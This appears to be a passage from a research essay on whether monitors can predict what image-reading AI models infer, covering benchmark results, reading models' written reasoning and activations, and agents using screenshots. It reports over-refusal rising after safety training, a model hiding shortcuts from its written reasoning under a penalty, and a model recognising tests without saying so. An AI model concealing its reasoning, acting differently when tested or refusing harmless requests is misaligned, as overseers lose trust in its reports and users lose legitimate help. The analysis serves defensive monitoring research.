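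Harm that only a set of images implies is easier to detect in an image generator, because a chat session already groups the pictures in order. Leng and colleagues tested a monitor that reads all of a user's requests so far before each new picture. It stopped 97.3% of 110 hateful stories before they were complete, and wrongly stopped 2 of 110 harmless ones. In a larger test, where the user supplied the first picture, it stopped 92.6% of the hateful stories and none of the harmless ones. The monitor could read the user's requests, and a platform usually has less information than that about an uploaded photograph. The monitor also couldn't connect the pictures if the user asked for each one in a separate session.

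## Can a monitor anticipate what a particular model will infer?

A monitor can work out what a set of images implies and still predict poorly what the target model will infer from it. Suppose a monitor recognises 76% of harmful sets and the target recognises 80%. If the monitor assumes that the target always agrees with it, it could be right about the target on anywhere from 56% to 96% of the sets, depending on how many of the same sets both miss. A monitor can also check the target directly by reading its written reasoning or internal activity, but most of the recent evidence on these methods comes from text.

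### What the pictures imply and what the model infers

If we showed a hundred people the picture of the man patting his pockets on his doorstep and then the one of the broken window, most would probably say that he had locked himself out and broken in. We could learn from their answers what the pictures imply to a competent reader, but we couldn't reliably predict what the insurance company's model will infer, because that also depends on the model, its instructions and the version of the pictures it receives. If the software shrinks the doorstep picture, the model may miss that the man is patting his pockets and infer a burglary.

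Suppose somebody sends a chatbot the three pictures that together suggest an overdose. There are four possibilities:

- **Both the monitor and the chatbot infer an overdose.** The monitor knows what the chatbot is responding to and can check whether the response is any good.
- **Only the monitor infers it.** The monitor may expect the chatbot to urge the user to call an ambulance, when the chatbot is about to describe three unrelated pictures.
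- **Only the chatbot infers it.** The chatbot may act on the inference, and the monitor won't know why.
- **Neither infers it.** The user gets no help, and the monitor raises no alarm.

The monitor and the target can also infer different events from the same pictures. If MiShield had been monitoring GPT-5.4 when GPT-5.4 wrongly inferred that the hobbyists' trading was an illicit sale, MiShield would have interpreted the pictures correctly but failed to predict GPT-5.4's inference.

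### How much a recall of 76% leaves open

GPT-5.4 missed about 24% of the harmful sets in the test by Lv and colleagues. If a company used it to monitor a hypothetical target that draws the harmful inference in 80% of such sets, then out of 1,000 harmful sets, the monitor would miss about 240 and the target would miss 200. We can't calculate from these rates how many sets both would miss.

| Out of 1,000 harmful sets | Errors overlap as much as possible | Errors are independent | Errors never overlap |
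|---|---|---|---|
| Both infer the harm | 760 | 608 | 560 |
| Only the monitor infers it | 0 | 152 | 200 |
| Only the target infers it | 40 | 192 | 240 |
| Neither infers it | 200 | 48 | 0 |

So the share of sets where the target makes an inference that the monitor misses could be anywhere from 4% to 24%. In general, if the monitor misses a share m and the target infers the harm in a share t, the share x where only the target infers it must satisfy

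max(0, m + t − 1) ≤ x ≤ min(m, t).

A monitor with 90% recall would have a range of 0% to 10%, so it could leave more of the target's inferences unnoticed than the monitor with 76% recall if the weaker monitor missed the same sets as the target.

If a monitor recognised every harmful set and predicted that the target would do the same, it would still be wrong about this target 20% of the time. Answering "yes" for every set would predict the target just as well.

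A company that wants to catch as many harmful sets as possible should choose a monitor that misses different sets from the target, although a monitor that misses the same sets will be better at predicting what the target will infer.

In the published scores, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 270 of the 287 harmful sets and GPT-5.4 caught 217. Even if GPT-5.4 missed all 17 sets that Claude missed, Claude alone would still have caught 53, or 18% of the total. GPT-5.4 would therefore be a poor guide to what Claude recognises in these pictures.

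Using Claude to monitor GPT-5.4 would cause a different problem, false alarms. Claude missed at most 17 harmful sets that GPT-5.4 flagged. But Claude flagged 94 of the harmless sets and GPT-5.4 flagged 18, so Claude flagged at least 76 (26%) of the harmless sets that GPT-5.4 did not.

These limits apply only to what the models said when asked whether a set was safe, not to what they would infer while doing another task.

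### How much models differ

*MIR-SafetyBench*, a benchmark from January 2026, shows how differently models can respond to the same images. In *The Side Effects of Being Smart*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 2,676 items, each with two to four images and a written request. A classifier judged whether each answer was harmful, and a language model sorted the safe answers into four kinds.

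| Model | Harmful answers | Safe answers: misunderstood | Safe answers: evasive | Safe answers: refused and explained why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46% | 47% | 50% | 2% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 88% | 8% | 90% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 5% | 52% | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 39% | 3% | 22% | 72% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 1% | 10% | 87% |

The last three columns are shares of each model's safe answers. The remaining safe answers are refusals without a reason (30% for GPT-4o).

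LLaVA-1.5-7B gave far fewer harmful answers than GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, but it was hardly safer in any useful sense. Almost half of its safe answers came from misunderstanding the request. Most of the rest were evasive, which Chen and colleagues define as understanding the harmful request but giving harmless, unhelpful information, such as general science on the topic.

Only misunderstandings clearly count as missed inferences, so we can use them to estimate how often each model failed to make the inference. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave safe answers to 53.5% of the items and misunderstood 46.5% of those, or about 25% of the whole benchmark. The same calculation gives about 1% for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking and 0.5% for GPT-5.1. These two models seem to have understood nearly all of the requests, but GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking answered harmfully 88% of the time and GPT-5.1 did so 15% of the time. A monitor that correctly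 predicted both models' inferences would still have to predict how each model would respond.

The 25% misunderstanding rate for LLaVA-1.5-7B may be too low, because a weak model's vague answer could look evasive when the model had misunderstood the item. If all of its evasive answers were misunderstandings, the rate would be about 51%.

The rate of harmful answers doesn't measure inference alone either. LLaVA-1.5-7B isn't built to handle several images at once, yet its rate was 46%, which suggests that a model can answer some of these requests harmfully without properly connecting the pictures.

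Chen and colleagues kept an item only if another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had answered it harmfully. The benchmark therefore can't measure how often models give harmful answers to ordinary sets of images, and it may make models that resemble Qwen2.5-VL-7B look worse than others. But because Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed on every item, another model's score shows how often it shares those failures, a use of the benchmark that Chen and colleagues don't discuss. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking shared 88% of the failures and GPT-5.1 shared 15%, so Qwen2.5-VL-7B would be a fairly good guide to GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking but a poor one to GPT-5.1.

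### Could a monitor go by the target's general ability?

Better models may be more likely to infer what a set of images implies, but they don't necessarily respond in the same way. Chen and colleagues found that two models with extra training in reasoning misunderstood fewer requests than the models they were compared with, but gave more harmful answers. For example, Kimi-VL's reasoning version misunderstood 10% of the requests that it answered safely, compared with 21% for the ordinary version, and its harmful answers rose from 75% to 78%.

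The pattern doesn't hold for the strongest models. GPT-5.1 was among the most capable models in the test and gave the fewest harmful answers. Size didn't reliably predict the rate of harmful answers either. InternVL3's rate rose from 78% with 8 billion parameters to 81% with 38 billion, then fell to 74% with 78 billion.

How often a model gives harmful answers also depends on how the images are connected. GPT-5.1 gave harmful answers to 26% of the items that follow an event as it unfolds, but only 5% of those based on an analogy. The three Gemini models in the test also did worst on unfolding events. The items closest to bridging inference show the start and end of a process but leave out the middle. On these, the rate of harmful answers ranged from 17% for GPT-5.1 to 89% for Skywork-R1V3-38B.

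A target's record with single images is also a poor guide. Chen and colleagues compared one-image and multi-image versions of 546 harmful questions, and GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 19% of the one-image versions and 65% of the multi-image ones. Part of that increase may come from how the items were selected, since all the multi-image versions had already drawn a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the one-image versions apparently hadn't. Still, a company that had tested GPT-4o only on single images would have been misled about how it responds to several.

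### A trained target may behave like a different model

A monitor could keep a record of how the target has responded to similar images. But the record may become useless when the developer retrains the target.

*Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset, MIS, in which each item contains two images and a neutral question. It also presents MIRage, a method that uses about 4,000 safety examples and 500 ordinary ones to train models to identify what is in both images, consider what the combination could mean, and then answer safely.

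Before this training, InternVL2.5-8B gave harmful answers to 84.5% of the 510 hard items, in which neither image contains anything explicitly harmful. Afterwards, it gave them to 0.2%. That is a drop from 431 items to one, so anybody who had used the old answers to predict the new ones would have been wrong on at least 430 of the 510. (For comparison, GPT-4o's rate was 65% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's was 39%.)

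It isn't clear how much the training improved the model's inferences. GPT-4o, which marked the answers, classified 99.8% of the trained model's answers as "safe with reasoning". But its marking instructions only required a safe answer that correctly described the objects in both images. A model could meet that standard by describing a camera and a bedroom and giving a general warning, without inferring that somebody might be planning to film a person secretly.

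Results on another benchmark, MSSBench, suggest that the model learned something narrower than one would expect from the 99.8% result. MSSBench pairs the same harmless question with different pictures, so that answering is safe in one situation and unsafe in another. After training, the model recognised 40% of the unsafe situations, up from 3%, but its accuracy on the safe ones fell from 99.7% to 87.7%.

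The model's rate of oversensitive responses to 300 harmless requests designed to look suspicious also rose from 5.7% to 20.3%. This is a drawback of the training, although Ding and colleagues say that MIRage preserves general abilities "without any trade-offs" and the model's average score on five general benchmarks did rise slightly. A monitor would have to anticipate these new mistakes too.

### Asking human reviewers

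People are probably the best judges of what a set of pictures implies, since they outscored the models in every test of missing events that included human participants. But being good at this can mislead a reviewer who is trying to predict what a model will infer. A reviewer who immediately sees that the ball broke the window may assume the model inferred it too, when the model may have treated the two pictures as separate scenes.

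One reviewer's inferences are also not a reliable guide to other people's, as the disagreements over the *Peanuts* strips showed. Several reviewers would be better, but a company could hardly assign them to every insurance claim.

Reviewers could better predict what a model will infer if they studied its past mistakes. If they knew that a small video model often reports the end of a dive without having seen it, they would expect it to do so again. They would also need to see the same input as the model, such as the 20 frames the software sampled rather than the full video. But the studies covered so far asked people what pictures meant, not what a particular model would infer from them, so they don't show how much these steps would help.

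### Giving a second model the same images

A second model is quicker than a person, and a copy of the target model should share many of its tendencies. But even a copy can give a different answer if it receives the images in a different form. Merging the images lowered GPT-5.4's recall by 17 percentage points, so it must have flagged at least 17% of the harmful sets only when the images were separate. A copy that received merged images would therefore not reliably predict how GPT-5.4 would respond to separate ones.

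The question put to the copy matters as much as the format. Asking whether the pictures show anything harmful tells the copy to look for harm, which the target may not have been told to do. It would be better to give the copy the target's own task, such as drafting the letter to the policyholder, and see which event the copy assumes in the letter.

The copy should also do the task several times, because models can give different answers to the same input. If it inferred a burglary in seven runs out of ten, our best guess would be that the target has a 70% chance of doing the same. With only ten runs, though, the 95% confidence interval would stretch from about 35% to 93%. Narrowing it would take many more runs, which is practical for a large insurance claim but not for every picture on a social network.

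A company might use a copy of the target model to predict what the target will infer, but a different model, or a person, should judge whether that inference is correct. If the target wrongly infers a burglary from images of a man on a doorstep, a copy will probably make the same mistake, so their agreement would not be evidence of what the man did.

### Captioning the images first

Another option is to describe the images in words and have a language model infer what they imply. *SIA* (Na, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does this for one image and a question. A model captions the image, then uses the caption, the question and five worked examples to infer what the user intends. It then uses that inference to answer the question.

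SIA made the models safer on SIUO, a test that pairs images and questions that are harmless separately but unsafe together. The share of items that Gemma3-IT-4B answered safely rose from 28% to 62% with SIA, and LLaVA-1.6-7B's rose from 19% to 52%. However, LLaVA's score for useful answers fell from 92% to 78%.

When Na and colleagues removed the image from the last step, leaving the caption, the question and the inferred intent, two of the three models became slightly safer. This doesn't establish that a caption can replace an image. The intent came from the caption in both versions, so the comparison doesn't show whether a model would have inferred something better from the image itself. SIUO also has only 167 items, so the differences of two to five percentage points amount to three to eight answers.

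This experiment doesn't involve linking two images, where captions would probably do worst, as the test with shuffled video shots suggested. The captioner describes each picture without access to the next one, so it might leave out a detail that only becomes important later, such as a scuffed tennis ball on the window sill.

Inferring a user's intent can also go too far. In one of SIA's five worked examples, a user looks at a picture of a political rally and asks what is written on the signs of the people on the left. The example teaches the model that the user may be trying to stir up criticism of one political side. The user could just as easily mean the left side of the photograph.

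SIA uses the same model for all three steps, so it isn't really a separate monitor. That may be an advantage, because if the target writes down its inference and then uses it to answer, a monitor can read the inference instead of guessing it. But the written inference may not be the one that determines the answer.

### Reading the target's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor may find the inference stated there. If the insurance model writes "the man probably forgot his key", the monitor has good reason to expect a letter about a locksmith.

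But a model's reasoning may not match what it does next. Chen and colleagues found that some answers in MIR-SafetyBench mentioned safety concerns but then gave the harmful instructions. A monitor that read only the concerns would have predicted a refusal.

Asking a model to write out its reasoning may also change its conclusion. Feng, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Faithful Reasoning in Comics for Small MLLMs* that step-by-step reasoning usually lowered models' accuracy on questions about the deeper meaning of comics, with the largest drops in small models. They suggest that the models settle on one interpretation before considering all the clues. The study tested interpretation of single comics, not inference of missing events. Still, if the target normally answers without written reasoning, a monitor that makes it reason in writing may observe an inference the target wouldn't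 otherwise have made.

Developers can also make written reasoning less informative by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a run with a penalty on written reasoning, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. If those signs track how many shortcuts the model actually took, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about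 as often as before, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

The run was small and not part of any production model, the shortcuts had nothing to do with images, and the model still mentioned most of them. But the result is a reason to be careful with a similar penalty in our case. If a developer penalized the insurance model for writing "he must be a burglar", the model might stop writing it but still call the police.

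More capable models may need to write down less of their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Neither finding is specifically about images. But connecting a ball to a broken window takes little reasoning compared with many of the problems these models can solve, so a strong model may well do it without writing anything.

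### Looking inside the target

If the target model doesn't write down its inference, a monitor might find it in the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes its input. This requires access to the activations, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

MIR-SafetyBench provides some evidence of this kind that does involve several images. Chen and colleagues measured attention entropy, which is low when a model concentrates its attention on a few positions and high when it spreads it widely. If position i gives position j the attention weight aᵢⱼ, the entropy at position i is

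Hᵢ = −Σⱼ aᵢⱼ log aᵢⱼ.

For example, a position that divides its attention equally among four others has an entropy of log 4, or about 1.39, while a position that attends to only one has an entropy of 0.

In the four open models that Chen and colleagues examined, harmful answers to multi-image items had lower entropy on average than safe ones. Single-image items showed no clear pattern. In the two reasoning models, the difference appeared mainly in the early part of the answer, roughly where the model writes its reasoning. The researchers suggest that these models focus on solving the puzzle at the expense of safety.

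That is possible, but they found a correlation, which could also arise because detailed instructions and vague replies draw on the input differently. (The lack of a pattern for single images counts somewhat against this, since those answers also included both kinds.) They also report average differences, without testing how well entropy predicts whether a particular answer will be harmful. Even a perfect predictor of harmful answers wouldn't identify the event the model had inferred, since entropy could be equally low whether the model inferred a burglary or a lost key.

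Newer methods are designed to read the content of a model's activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other is trained to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. A better reconstruction implies that the description contains more information about the activation.

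These descriptions have revealed things a model had inferred from context but not stated, such as a user's occupation. They have also revealed signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested when it hadn't said so. A description such as "the ball has broken the window", taken from the activations just before the model starts its answer, would be close to what our monitor needs. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions, so somebody would have to check them by other means, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did for their case studies.

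Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a simpler tool called the J++ lens, which picks out concepts a model uses partway through its reasoning. It estimates how small changes in a layer's activations would affect the model's later processing. Earlier versions averaged those estimates over many pieces of text, including some very noisy ones. The new version groups similar activations, makes a separate estimate for each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably, though they present this as preliminary work.

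The published results for these two tools come from language models processing text. An inference from pictures might be just as readable, because a multimodal model processes visual tokens and words in the same layers, or it might be harder to find, because it may be spread over many visual tokens. A good first test would use the five versions of the frog and saxophone story proposed earlier. If a tool outputs "the frog is in the saxophone" when the model is given both pictures, but not when either is missing, the tool has probably detected the inference.

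Lindsey says that Anthropic already uses tools of this kind in some of its monitors, but that they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Anyone using such a tool to monitor inferences from images would also need to know how often it reports an inference that the model never made.

### Agents that read successive screenshots

Chen and colleagues tested single exchanges, and they note that their results don't cover longer interactions or models that use tools. An AI agent that operates a computer by reading screenshots uses tools and works through long interactions. It also has to make bridging inferences constantly, because a screenshot shows the result of an action more often than the action itself.

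Suppose an agent fills in a payment form, and the next screenshot shows the account page with no confirmation message. The balance has fallen by the amount of the payment, so a careful reader would infer that the payment went through. If the agent overlooks the balance and infers that the payment failed, it may pay again. The monitor could interpret both screenshots correctly and still fail to anticipate the second payment.

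Even infrequent prediction errors also add up over a long task. A monitor that correctly predicted the agent's inference 95% of the time would be right at every step of a 20-step task only about 36% of the time, if its errors were independent.

The monitor can correct its expectations as the agent works, because each click is evidence of what the agent has inferred. It therefore doesn't need to predict all 20 steps at the start. This works well for mistakes like opening the wrong menu, but the correction comes too late for a payment that can't be reversed. The monitor would need to check the agent's inference before allowing such an action, perhaps by asking the agent whether the first payment succeeded and comparing the answer with the balance.

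A test of this ability should score the monitor's predictions against what the agent does next, including when the agent is wrong. It should also include a simple baseline that predicts the agent will infer whatever most people infer from the same screenshots. A monitor that can't beat this baseline may interpret screenshots well, but it adds no useful information specific to this agent.
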